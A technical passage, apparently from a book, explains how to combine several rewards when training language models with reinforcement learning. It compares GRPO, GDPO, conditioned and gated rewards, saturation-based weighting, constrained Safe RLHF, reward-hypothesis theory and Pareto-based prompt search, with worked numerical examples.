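Suppose the model answers a mathematics problem four times and only the first answer is correct. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. The software adjusts the weights to make every token (a word or piece of a word) in the first answer more likely and every token in the others less likely. A cap limits how much changing a token's probability can improve the training objective in any one update. If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

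### What a sum discards

The usual way to train on several rewards is to add them up and apply GRPO to the total. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong et al., 2026) shows what this loses, using an example with two rollouts and two binary rewards.

If one rollout earns nothing and the other earns one reward, the totals are 0 and 1. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. If the better rollout earns both rewards, the totals are 0 and 2. The mean rises to 1 and the standard deviation to 1.41, so the advantages are still −0.71 and +0.71, and training reinforces the better rollout no more strongly for earning both rewards than for earning one.

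Not dividing by the standard deviation solves the two-rollout example, because the advantages would then be ±0.5 in the first case and ±1 in the second. However, this method did badly in the experiments described below.

### Normalising each reward separately

The method that Liu and colleagues propose, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), changes the order of the steps. For each reward *k*, it first calculates a separate advantage within the group:

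*A*ₖ,ⱼ = (*r*ₖ,ⱼ − mean of reward *k* in the group) / standard deviation of reward *k* in the group.

It then adds these up, with weights if some rewards matter more:

*A*ⱼ = *w*₁*A*₁,ⱼ + *w*₂*A*₂,ⱼ + … + *w*ₙ*A*ₙ,ⱼ.

Finally, it subtracts the mean of these sums over the whole batch of questions and divides by their standard deviation, so that adding more rewards does not make the updates larger. In some of the researchers' runs without this step, the model failed to learn. The table leaves this step out because it rescales all the advantages together.

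| Totals of the two rollouts | Advantages under GRPO | Advantages under GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −1.41, +1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| Equal | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The last row includes the case in which each rollout earns a different reward. GDPO gives the first rollout +0.71 for one reward and −0.71 for the other, which cancel. With equal weights, the scores also cancel for three rollouts that score 1, 1, 0 on one reward and 0, 0, 1 on the other, because they normalise to 0.58, 0.58, −1.15 and −0.58, −0.58, 1.15. Liu and colleagues give this as an example of rollouts with equal totals that GDPO can separate.

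GDPO does separate rollouts with equal totals when one reward is rarer than the other in the group, as in this invented case.

| Rollout | First reward | Second reward | Total | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.50 | +0.63 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | +0.50 | +0.37 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | +0.50 | +0.37 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.50 | −1.37 |

The first rollout gets the largest advantage because no other rollout earned the first reward.

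### GDPO's results on tools, mathematics and code

In the tool-calling experiment, Liu and colleagues trained two small Qwen2.5 models on 4,000 examples, with four rollouts per question. One reward was either 0 or 1, depending on whether the output had the correct format. The other ranged from −3 to 3, depending on how well the model's tool calls matched the correct ones. The results are averages over five training runs.

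| Model | Method | Tool-calling accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| 1.5 billion weights | GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| 1.5 billion weights | GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3 billion weights | GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| 3 billion weights | GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

GDPO did better on both measures at both sizes. Part of the difference may come from the scales of the rewards. In a plain sum, the correctness reward has six times the range of the format reward, whereas GDPO brings the two to the same scale. A larger weight on format might have given GRPO some of the same benefit.

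For mathematics, the researchers trained three models with between 1.5 and 7 billion weights, using 16 rollouts per problem. One reward was for a correct answer and the other for staying within 4,000 tokens. Across the three models and five benchmarks, GDPO was more accurate than GRPO in 10 of 15 comparisons, less accurate in four and level in one. Its responses exceeded the length limit less often in all 15. The advantage was clearest for the smallest model, which scored 29.4% on AIME, a hard competition, with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO. Before training, that model scored 29.8%, but 91.5% of its responses were over the limit. The main benefit of training was therefore shorter answers, with less loss of accuracy under GDPO.

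With the smallest model, GRPO's correctness reward began to fall after about 400 training steps and its longest responses grew sharply, while GDPO kept improving on both measures.

In the coding experiment, a model with 7 billion weights trained on 24,000 problems. With rewards for passing tests and for brevity, GDPO's pass rate was 1.1 to 3.3 points higher than GRPO's on all four benchmarks. With a third reward, for code that runs without errors, the two methods had almost the same pass rates, but GDPO's programs crashed less often and its responses were shorter. Under GDPO, adding the third reward cut the share of faulty programs on one benchmark from 13.2% to 2.5%, but it also lowered the pass rate on all four, by up to 3.3 points.

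Liu and colleagues report repeated training runs only for tool calling, so the smaller differences in mathematics and coding could be chance.

### When one reward is easier than another

Lowering the weight on brevity to prioritize correctness often has little effect. In the mathematics runs, both methods reached a nearly perfect length reward within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. When Liu and colleagues lowered the length weight for the 7-billion-parameter model from 1 to 0.75 and 0.5, the share of AIME responses over the length limit changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. It rose clearly only at a weight of 0.25.

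GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's total rewards, which can cancel the weight on a length reward. Suppose the model gets a hard problem wrong four times, with two short answers and two long ones. If the length reward has weight *w*, the totals are *w*, *w*, 0 and 0. Their standard deviation is proportional to *w*, so the advantages are +0.87 for the short answers and −0.87 for the long ones, whether *w* is 1 or 0.01. The model therefore learns to write shorter wrong answers on every problem it cannot yet solve. GDPO applies the weight after normalising within the group, so the weight doesn't cancel, but training still favours short wrong answers.

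The solution is to condition the easier reward on the harder one:

conditioned length reward = 1 if the answer is short and correct, and 0 otherwise.

All four wrong answers now score zero and have no effect on training. A long correct answer scores 1 and a short correct answer scores 2, so the sum ranks correctness above brevity. The sum also now identifies which rewards a rollout earned, because only a correct answer that is too long scores 1.

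The table shows the effect on the 7-billion-weight model's AIME results.

| Training | GRPO: accuracy | GRPO: over the limit | GDPO: accuracy | GDPO: over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| Plain length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Conditioned length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With both changes, the model was more accurate than before training and exceeded the length limit far less often. Conditioning helped GDPO on three of the five benchmarks, but helped GRPO only on AIME. It also made the effect of the weights more predictable, since lowering the weight on length now steadily increased the share of long answers. However, the model is not rewarded for brevity on problems it cannot solve, which probably explains why so many AIME responses were over the limit.

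### Llama 2's switch between two rewards

Conditional rewards are older than GRPO. Meta used one in 2023 to train Llama 2, a family of chat models. It had two reward models, which are networks trained to predict which responses people prefer. One scored helpfulness and the other safety, both from 0 to 1. The training software used only one score for each response:

- the safety score, if Meta had tagged the prompt as likely to draw an unsafe response, or if the safety score was below 0.15;
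- the helpfulness score, in all other cases.

A response to an ordinary prompt that scored 0.10 for safety and 0.95 for helpfulness therefore counted as 0.10. With a safety score of 0.20, it would have counted as 0.95. The software then rescaled the scores and subtracted a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

The switch stops a helpful but clearly unsafe response from earning a high reward, which a weighted sum might allow. But on ordinary prompts, the model earns no extra reward for becoming safer once its safety score passes 0.15, and on tagged prompts it earns none for being helpful. The threshold also caught only 55% of unsafe responses on Meta's safety test set, though 89% of the responses it flagged were unsafe.

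### Five rewards for a search agent

Verma's search agent shows how a sum of rewards can fail over a long training run. The four-billion-weight model answered factual questions by searching a fixed copy of Wikipedia. When Verma rewarded only correct answers, the agent's accuracy levelled off below that of a smaller published agent. It often answered from memory without searching, and a reward for the final answer gives no information about how to search.

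Verma therefore added up five terms:

*R* = F1 + *w*₁ × grounding − *w*₂ × cost − *w*₃ × redundancy − *w*₄ × invalid actions.

F1 measures how closely the words of the answer match those of the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 1. Grounding measures how much of the answer appears in the passages the agent retrieved. The other three terms penalize using many searches, repeating similar queries and making malformed tool calls.

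At step 500, the agent answered about 26.8% of held-out questions exactly right. By step 1,000, the training score had risen to about 0.50 and about 88% of answers were grounded, but accuracy had fallen to about 19.9%. At step 1,302, the run collapsed into overlong, truncated output. Verma doubled the maximum length in case truncation was the cause, but the run collapsed again at step 1,416.

Verma blames the form of the reward. Each term counts toward the reward whether or not the answer is right, and a well-grounded, frugal answer is easier to produce than a correct one. Verma also writes that the agent learned to "search a lot", but the log records about one query per question at step 1,000. That fits the reward formula better, since two of its penalties discourage searching.

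### The correctness gate

Verma's solution multiplies the four behavioural terms by a gate that depends on F1:

*R* = F1 + F1 × sigmoid(F1) × (behavioural terms), where sigmoid(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ˣ).

| F1 | Gate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 |
| 0.7 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.73 |

Suppose one rollout gives a wrong answer (F1 of 0) with excellent behaviour, scored +0.4, and another gives a partly correct answer (F1 of 0.3) with slightly poor behaviour, scored −0.1. Adding the scores gives rewards of 0.4 and 0.2, so the model learns to prefer the wrong answer. The gated rewards are 0 and 0.28.

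Verma argues for a smooth gate over an on-off switch partly because it gives a nearly correct answer some credit for good behaviour, so the model can learn good search behaviour before its answers are perfect. Verma's other reason, that a smooth gate keeps the reward differentiable, is mistaken because GRPO treats the reward only as a number attached to a rollout and never differentiates it.

The gate also switches off the penalties when the answer is wrong. An agent that fails after 20 useless searches gets the same reward, zero, as one that fails after a single search. In later advice on agents that use websites, Verma always keeps the rewards and penalties for valid tool calls, safety and repeated actions active, and gates only extras such as efficiency. If the penalties add up to more than about 1.08, the reward for a nearly perfect answer falls as F1 rises, because the gate lets through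 more of the penalties.

A gate can also leave the model with too little reward to learn from. If the model almost never gets an answer even partly right, the gate stays shut and the behavioural terms have no effect. Verma recommends training on example solutions first, giving partial credit, or starting with easier questions.

Verma tested the design by changing one part of the reward or training method at a time. With F1 as the only reward, the agent made many pointless tool calls and collapsed, and Verma stopped the run at about step 600. With all five terms but no gate, the agent did not collapse but did worse than with the gate. The gate therefore seems to improve learning more than it prevents collapse. Verma also tried removing individual terms, but the run without grounding ran out of memory, the one without cost stopped at about step 250, and the one without redundancy had not started.

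In Verma's main comparison, the finished agent answered an average of 28.2% of questions correctly across six datasets, compared with 33.9% for the smaller published agent, though it scored higher on two of the datasets. Verma credits the gated reward for those two wins. However, two of the agent's scores, 61.1% on TriviaQA and 33.3% on Natural Questions, also appear in the book as the results of a run that tested a better description of the search tool, so it is unclear how much of the agent's performance is due to the gate.

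### Why GDPO failed with five rewards

Verma also tried normalising the search agent's rewards separately. The book calls this Group-Decomposed Policy Optimization, also abbreviated GDPO, and says it is distinct from NVIDIA's method, which Liu and colleagues describe. Both methods share the central step of standardising each reward within the group and then combining the results.

None of the four variants beat the gated sum. The first, with five separate rewards, failed to learn. The second, which used rewards for search strategy, was unstable and crashed. The third added a gate but ran out of memory at about step 213 without learning anything. The fourth, which tried to budget each reward's contribution, had learned nothing by about step 250.

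Verma mainly argues that separate normalisation made the rewards' updates contradict one another because the rewards were correlated. Correlation alone would not do this, since two rewards that rise together push the model in the same direction. Conflict arises when a good rollout earns one reward but loses another, as when an extra search improves the answer but costs more.

Verma's other explanation, that normalising diluted the correctness signal, is more convincing. Suppose that within a group, F1 has a standard deviation of 0.3, the other four weighted terms each have a standard deviation of 0.05, and all five are uncorrelated. In a plain sum, F1 accounts for 90% of the variance of the total. After separate normalisation with equal weights, it accounts for 20%. Giving F1 a weight of 6 would bring its share back to 90%.

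The two sets of experiments differ in several ways that could explain the opposite results.

| | Liu and colleagues | Verma |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Tool calls, mathematics, code | Searching over several turns |
| Model size | 1.5 to 7 billion weights | 4 billion weights |
| Rewards | Two or three | Five in the first variant |
| Repeated runs | Five for tool calling | Four variants, no repeats described |
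| Compared with | GRPO on the same rewards | A gated sum with an extra method for keeping outputs varied |

Verma's comparison changed more than the normalisation, and two of the four runs failed for technical reasons, so it is weak evidence against GDPO in general. It is still a good reason to be cautious about adding several minor rewards and weighting them equally.

Other researchers' tests mostly favour GDPO. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tool-calling comparison on a newer version of the benchmark. GDPO was ahead of GRPO with the smaller model, 33.8% to 32.6%, but behind with the larger one, 35.6% to 36.3%. GDPO also did better at summarising forum posts, by 18.8 to 18.2 out of 20. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger lead for GDPO in mathematics, 42.6% to 33.2%, over two or three runs of each method. GDPO is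 a sensible default for two or three rewards of similar importance. With one main goal and several minor ones, the developer should give the main goal a large weight or make the rewards for the minor goals conditional on meeting it.

### Shifting weight as rewards saturate

Separate normalisation has a weakness late in training, when the model has nearly mastered one of the rewarded skills. Suppose 15 of 16 rollouts have the right format. Under GDPO, the remaining one gets a format advantage of −3.75, which can easily outweigh its advantage for correctness. Much of the training still goes towards a skill the model already has. Two methods from 2026 automatically reduce the weight of such rewards.

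SA-MRPO, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, uses each reward's average over the batch. If *s*ₖ is that average as a fraction of the reward's possible range, the weight becomes

*w*ₖ × (1 − *s*ₖ)^γ.

With γ = 0, this is ordinary GDPO. With γ = 1 and equal starting weights, if the format reward has reached 95% of its range and the correctness reward 40%, the new weights are 0.05 and 0.60, so correctness counts 12 times as much as format.

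SA-MRPO can make a rollout less likely when GDPO would make it more likely. For example, a rollout with a normalised advantage of +1.5 for format and −1 for correctness has a positive total of +0.5 under GDPO. Under SA-MRPO, the total is 1.5 × 0.05^γ − 0.60^γ, which is negative once γ exceeds ln(1.5) / ln(12), or about 0.16.

The other method, SAW (stage-aware dynamic weighting), uses the coefficient of variation, which is a reward's standard deviation divided by its mean. Each reward's weight is its share of the sum of these ratios. If correctness has a mean of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.05, its ratio is about 0.05. If format has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4, its ratio is 2, and it gets about 97% of the weight. SAW works with either GRPO or GDPO.

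In the tool-calling runs by He and colleagues, correctness levelled off after 25 to 30 steps and format improved later, so which reward saturates first depends on the task. SAW made format improve sooner, but changed final accuracy by only 0.1 to 1.0 points, depending on the model and the method it was added to. The researchers averaged over repeated tests rather than repeated training runs. SAW added less than 3% to training time, while an alternative method that compares the updates from each reward added about 160% to 190%.

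Wang and colleagues compared the methods on a seven-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics problems with rewards for correctness and brevity. The table shows averages over four benchmarks.

| Method | Accuracy | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 47.8% | 2,212 |
| GRPO | 33.2% | 834 |
| GDPO | 42.6% | 487 |
| SAW | 47.4% | 855 |
| SA-MRPO (γ = 0.75) | 49.9% | 856 |

Three other recent methods scored between 39.5% and 45.3%. SA-MRPO was the only one to finish above the untrained model, and even it fell from 50.0% to 28.3% on AIME. It led SAW by 2.5 points, but results varied by about two points between runs of the same method, so their order is uncertain.

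SA-MRPO's lead over GDPO is larger, but its answers were also 76% longer. Once the model had learned to be brief, the method put more weight on correctness and allowed longer reasoning. Wang and colleagues found the same trade-off in other tests, each with a single training run. In mathematics, SA-MRPO was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons but broke the length limit more often in 10 of the 15. In coding, it passed more tests on three of four benchmarks but also produced more faulty programs on three.

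Both methods can misestimate how much is left to learn. If 30% of the reference answers in the training data are wrong, a model that solves every problem will still average a correctness reward of about 0.7, so SA-MRPO will keep giving correctness a substantial weight. With SAW, adding a constant to every score lowers the ratio, and therefore the weight, even though the differences between rollouts stay the same.

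Neither is well suited to protecting a capability. If a model already refuses 99% of harmful requests, SA-MRPO with γ = 0.75 multiplies the weight on refusal by 0.03. The weight rises again only once the model starts refusing less often, and the method sets no minimum acceptable refusal rate.

### Setting a limit for each reward

Constrained training does set such a level. The developer maximises one reward while keeping the average of each other measure within a limit:

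maximise the average of *R*, subject to average of *C*ᵢ ≤ *d*ᵢ for every *i*.

Each *C*ᵢ is a cost, such as a score for harmfulness, and *d*ᵢ is the highest average the developer will accept. The usual method gives each cost a multiplier λᵢ, which starts at zero or a small positive value, and trains the model on

*R* − λ₁*C*₁ − λ₂*C*₂ − …

The developer chooses a limit for each cost, and the software adjusts the cost's multiplier, or weight, during training. It raises the multiplier while the cost is above its limit and lowers it, though never below zero, while the cost is below.

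Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) applied this to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its responses, in *Safe RLHF*. They asked people to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, trained a reward model on the first set of judgements and a cost model on the second, and limited the average cost. With one cost, the combined advantage is

*A* = (*A*_R − λ*A*_C) / (1 + λ).

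A response that is more helpful than average (*A*_R = +1) but also more harmful (*A*_C = +0.5) has an advantage of +1 when λ = 0 and −0.125 when λ = 3, so training shifts from encouraging the response to discouraging it as the multiplier rises. Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful responses to the researchers' test prompts fell from about 53% to about 2.5%, and people judged the model more helpful than before. Fixed weights gave a worse balance between helpfulness and harmlessness in the same study.

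The multiplier moves in the opposite direction from a saturation weight, because it grows when a protected score gets worse. But the limit applies to the average of the cost model's scores, so a few very harmful responses can pass if most are harmless, and the scores themselves may be wrong. The multiplier also takes time to adjust, so a checkpoint saved before it does can be over the limit. A laboratory that trains this way still needs to test each checkpoint on its protected capabilities.

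### One advantage for each rollout

GDPO, conditional rewards, saturation weights and constrained training all produce a single advantage for each rollout, or for each token in methods that score tokens separately. The way the software updates the model makes this hard to avoid. Let *g* be the change in the weights that would make a rollout more likely. Before any cap on the size of the update, reward *k* contributes *w*ₖ*A*ₖ*g*, and the contributions add up to

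*w*₁*A*₁*g* + *w*₂*A*₂*g* + … = (*w*₁*A*₁ + *w*₂*A*₂ + …) × *g*.

Calculating a separate update for each reward and then adding the updates gives the same result as adding the advantages first. With either method and equal weights, a rollout with an advantage of +1 for reasoning and −1 for truthfulness has no more effect on the model than one that is average on both. Its gain in reasoning and loss in truthfulness are visible only in the logs.

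## Whether one number can replace the vector

Once a laboratory has ranked its checkpoints, it can always record the ranking with one number per checkpoint. If it ranks B first, then C, A and the incumbent, it can give them 4, 3, 2 and 1. These numbers only record a decision, so the laboratory must first be able to rank every pair. A training reward must also rank the many imperfect versions of a model that appear during training, which is harder.

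### What makes an objective vector-valued

An objective is vector-valued if the training system compares outcomes on their separate scores, without fixed weights, and may return several models instead of one. Many systems that measure several things do not meet this definition.

| What the laboratory does | What decides between two models in training | What training returns |
|---|---|---|
| Logs four scores but rewards only reasoning | Reasoning | One model |
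| Adds up four rewards | The weighted sum | One model |
| Maximises reasoning within limits on the other scores | The limits, then reasoning | One model |
| Looks for models that no other model dominates | Dominance | A set of models |

GDPO belongs in the second row because it normalises each reward separately but then adds the results. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, call the last row a multi-policy problem and the others single-policy problems. (A policy is the rule a model uses to choose its actions.) A single-policy problem with several rewards always needs a further rule for trading them off. *LEMUR* (2026), a recent multi-policy example, learns a separate reward model from each stream of human feedback and trains a set of policies together on the resulting vector.

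### The argument for a single number

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that any goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number received over time. In *Reward is Enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton proposed that reward maximisation could also account for intelligence. They imagined an agent that earns +1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect more, it might have to learn to navigate, use tools and persuade people to help.

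The formal case for a single number comes from decision theory. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences meet four conditions chooses as if maximising the expected value of one number, called utility. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) adapted the argument to reinforcement learning. The conditions are stated below for checkpoints, where a gamble could be a training run that might produce either of two checkpoints.

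1. **Completeness.** For any two options, the developer prefers one or is indifferent between them.
2. **Transitivity.** If X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
3. **Independence.** If the developer prefers X to Y, they also prefer a coin flip between X and Z to a coin flip between Y and Z.
4. **Continuity.** If X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.

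The last condition shows where the number comes from. Suppose a developer ranks B first, C second and the incumbent last, and assigns B a utility of 1 and the incumbent a utility of 0. If the developer is indifferent between C and a gamble with a 70% chance of B and a 30% chance of the incumbent, C's utility is 0.7.

A reward paid out step by step needs a fifth condition, which governs how an extra step at the start changes the comparison between two sequences. Bowling and colleagues proved that preferences meet all five conditions if and only if

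utility of a sequence = reward for the first step + γ × utility of the rest,

where γ, between 0 and 1, can depend on the first step. Anyone who thinks that no such reward can capture a goal must therefore reject one of the five conditions, or dispute the way Bowling and colleagues translate goals into preferences.

The theorem summarises preferences that the developer already has, so the developer can't use it to work out how much truthfulness a point of reasoning is worth. It also doesn't imply that utility is a weighted sum of the four scores, since a point of truthfulness might matter much more at a score of 62 than at 74.

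Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied to Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton. They accept that a scalar reward could produce some abilities, such as imitation, but object to it as a way of stating what people want. Their most practical argument is that a system that has learned about each reward separately can adapt quickly when priorities change, whereas one that has seen only the total has no record of what went into it. Similarly, a laboratory that stored only B's average of 72.75 from a gate could not work out how B would rank under new weights.

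The two sides also disagree about whether the scalar or the vector case is the general one. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton treat problems with several objectives as special cases of maximising a scalar. Vamplew and colleagues point out that a scalar is a vector of length one, so a method for vectors also handles scalars. However, such a method still needs a rule for choosing what to do.

### Whether a developer can rank A and C

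Completeness is the condition a developer is most likely to fail. Compared with C, candidate A is 11 points better at reasoning and 5 points better at refusing harmful requests, but 9 points worse at tool use and 12 points worse on truthfulness. A developer may have no settled preference between the two.

Having no view on whether A or C is better differs from being indifferent between them. If the developer were exactly indifferent, adding one point to A's reasoning score should make them prefer A. If they still cannot choose, they have no view. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis has to rule out goals that leave some options unranked.

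*Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Aumann, 1962) developed a theory of utility that drops the completeness condition. Aumann thought completeness was perhaps the most questionable of the standard conditions, both as a description of people and as a standard of rationality. *Expected Utility Without the Completeness Axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok) later showed that a set of utility functions can represent incomplete preferences. One option is at least as good as another only if every function in the set agrees.

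Suppose a developer is sure only that reasoning deserves between 25% and 35% of the weight, with the rest split equally among the other scores. The table gives each candidate's gain over the incumbent in the weighted sum.

| Weight on reasoning | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.00 | 2.75 | 2.25 |
| 35% | 2.47 | 2.92 | 2.08 |
| 50% | 4.67 | 3.17 | 1.83 |

The order of A and C changes as the weight varies between 25% and 35%, so the developer cannot rank them. But B is ahead of both throughout that range, so the gate can still select B. Incomplete preferences are a problem only when the best candidates cannot be ranked against each other. If the range extended to 50%, the developer could not rank A and B either.

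In a 1964 correction, Aumann reported that one theorem in the original paper was false as stated, but that it holds when a finite number of linear functions define the preferences. A weight range such as 25% to 35% meets this condition, because two candidates that rank the same way at both ends rank the same way at every weight in between.

The usual objection to incomplete preferences is that they allow a series of acceptable swaps to end in a loss. Let C′ be a copy of C that is one point worse on everything. With weights between 25% and 35%, the developer cannot rank A against either C or C′. A gate that accepts any candidate not clearly worse than the incumbent could therefore move from C to A and then from A to C′. Requiring a clear improvement prevents this, because every function in the set must rise at each step. The drawback is that the result can depend on the order in which candidates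 arrive. Without B, whichever of A and C arrived first would stay.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many philosophers deny that rationality requires complete preferences, but most decision theorists require that a person could complete them without contradiction. The developer in the example meets this requirement, since any weight from 25% to 35% would complete its preferences consistently. Many different single numbers are therefore compatible with everything the developer believes, and picking one of them decides between A and C for a reason the developer does not have.

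### What a reward cannot express

Even a developer with complete preferences may be unable to turn them into a training reward. A Markov reward depends only on the current situation and the action taken. Skalse and Abate proved that a single Markov reward can rank all policies in the same order as a rule for combining several rewards only if that rule amounts to a weighted sum. Apart from degenerate cases, this excludes putting the rewards in priority order, judging a policy by its lowest reward, counting how many thresholds it meets, and maximising one reward subject to a floor on another.

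The two specialists from earlier, with scores of (10, 0) and (0, 10), show why no single reward can reproduce the worst-case rule. A policy that tosses a coin at the start to choose which specialist to act as averages (5, 5). The worst-case rule gives this policy 5 and each specialist 0. But under any single reward, the policy's expected total is the average of the specialists' totals, so it can't be higher than both.

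This result concerns the whole ranking of policies. Skalse and Abate note that if only the best policy matters, some Markov reward can make any given policy optimal, as long as that policy always takes the same action in the same situation. They require the reward to rank imperfect policies correctly too, because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best one.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that there are tasks no Markov reward can express, and gives efficient algorithms for checking whether a given task is one of them. One kind of inexpressible task requires consistency, such as writing a document in either British or American spelling but not a mixture. If a reward scores each word separately and makes both consistent styles optimal, then both spellings must be optimal at every word, so a mixture is optimal too.

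This limit matters less for language models, because training software usually scores the complete rollout and can check it for consistency. Bowling and colleagues show that the first four conditions are enough for a reward that may depend on everything that has happened so far. The limit on averages still applies, because no single rollout shows how often a model refuses harmful requests across all its users.

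Suppose a laboratory wants the highest reasoning score with an average refusal score of at least 88. Checkpoint E scores 80 for reasoning and 86 for refusal, which is below the limit, so the laboratory prefers A, which scores 72 and 89. Now suppose that half of all requests go to B whether the laboratory chooses A or E.

| Mixture | Reasoning | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Half A, half B | 68 | 89.5 |
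| Half E, half B | 72 | 88 |

Both mixtures meet the limit, so the laboratory now prefers the one with E. This reversal breaks the independence condition, and Bowling and colleagues give a similar example for constrained problems in general. Sending a third of requests to E and the rest to A would do better still, with 74.7 for reasoning and exactly 88 for refusal. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) likewise states that a constrained goal may need a randomised policy, whereas a scalar reward always has a best policy that is deterministic.

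The reversal is reasonable if 88 is a real limit, such as one in a contract. If the laboratory chose 88 only because harmful answers do damage, and each does about the same amount, a single reward with a fixed penalty for each harmful answer would express its view better than a limit.

A strict priority on safety breaks the continuity condition instead. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) study a developer for whom one outcome is so bad that no gain justifies any extra chance of it. They show that such preferences need two numbers, compared in order of priority. Few laboratories can hold this view, since releasing any model carries some risk. A developer who would accept a one-in-a-billion chance of the outcome for a large enough benefit can use a single number with a very large penalty.

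### One direction for each update

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) observes that much of the history of rewards has more to do with how well they suit computation than with what they can express. The practical case for a scalar is that each training step changes the weights in only one direction, and each request gets only one answer.

The first point is correct, but the direction does not have to come from weights fixed in advance. In a batch of many rollouts, each reward has its own gradient, which is the direction of change that would raise that reward fastest. Multiple-gradient descent, which the mathematician Jean-Antoine Désidéri described in 2012, calculates new weights for these gradients at every step. With gradients *g*₁ to *g*ₖ, it finds the weights λ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, that make

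*d* = λ₁*g*₁ + … + λₖ*g*ₖ

as short as possible, and then moves the model in direction *d*. Unless *d* is zero, a small enough step raises every reward. If *d* is zero, no direction raises all of them at once to a first approximation, and the method stops.

Suppose a model had only two weights, and the gradient was (4, 0) for the reasoning reward and (−2, 1) for the truthfulness reward. The table shows how fast each reward changes at the start of a step.

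| Method | Weights for reasoning and truthfulness | Direction | Reasoning | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.50, 0.50 | (1, 0.5) | +4.00 | −1.50 |
| Multiple-gradient descent | 0.35, 0.65 | (0.11, 0.65) | +0.43 | +0.43 |

Multiple-gradient descent avoids the loss of truthfulness, but reasoning improves much more slowly. It still uses a weighted sum, with weights that change from step to step, so each rollout still gets a single advantage.

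Those weights depend on the units of the rewards. If the laboratory multiplied the truthfulness reward by ten, the method would raise reasoning by 2.37 and truthfulness by only 0.24 in its original units. Nobody chooses the final trade-off either, because the method stops at the first point where the rewards conflict, and that point depends on where training began. Starting from A, the method could not reach C, because every route there would lower reasoning at some stage.

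The guarantee covers only small steps and exact gradients, but training software estimates gradients from a limited number of rollouts. Tests by He and colleagues also showed that separate gradients make training much slower.

A laboratory eventually has to decide which model answers a request, but it can wait until it has seen the trade-offs between the alternatives. Vamplew and colleagues recommend a cycle in which the system learns a set of policies, someone selects one that fits current priorities, and a later review can select another without retraining.

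### Keeping a Pareto set of candidates

A developer can delay the choice by keeping every candidate that is best at something. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) does this for a language model's prompts while the model's weights stay fixed, and repeats the process until its budget runs out.

1. Pick a parent prompt from the pool.
2. Run it on a few training problems.
3. Have a language model read the results and propose a better prompt.
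4. Test the new prompt on the same few problems, and discard it if its average score has not improved.
5. Otherwise, add it to the pool and test it on the full validation set.

To choose parents, GEPA finds the prompts with the top score on each validation problem and removes any that another prompt dominates. Suppose prompt P solves problems 1, 2 and 3, Q solves only problem 4, and R solves problems 1 and 2. GEPA removes R, because P dominates it. It then picks P with probability 3/4 and Q with probability 1/4, in proportion to the number of problems each is best on. A greedy search would always pick P, so its later prompts might never include whatever allowed Q to solve problem 4.

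Agrawal and colleagues compared ways of choosing the parent on an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, holding everything else the same. The benchmarks cover answering questions that need several documents (HotpotQA), following instructions (IFBench), checking claims (HoVer) and protecting private details (PUPA).

| Parent | HotpotQA | IFBench | HoVer | PUPA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 42.3 | 36.9 | 35.3 | 80.8 | 48.8 |
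| Always the best on average | 58.3 | 30.4 | 45.3 | 85.5 | 54.9 |
| One of the best four on average | 57.3 | 36.4 | 41.0 | 81.1 | 54.0 |
| One from the Pareto set | 62.3 | 38.6 | 52.3 | 91.9 | 61.3 |

Choosing from the Pareto set gained 12.4 points on average, about twice as much as greedy selection, and came first on all four benchmarks. This is good evidence for using a vector during a search, but it comes from one model, and GEPA's vector has one entry for each problem instead of one for each capability. GEPA also uses a single number at the end, when it selects the prompt with the best average.

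*Generative Adversarial Loops* (2026) describes a version closer to a capability vector. Its evaluator returns scores on several objectives, and GEPA uses them to choose parents, but one combined score still decides whether to accept a new candidate. If the evaluator returned the four scores from the worked example as a vector, A, B and C would all remain available as parents, whatever their combined scores.

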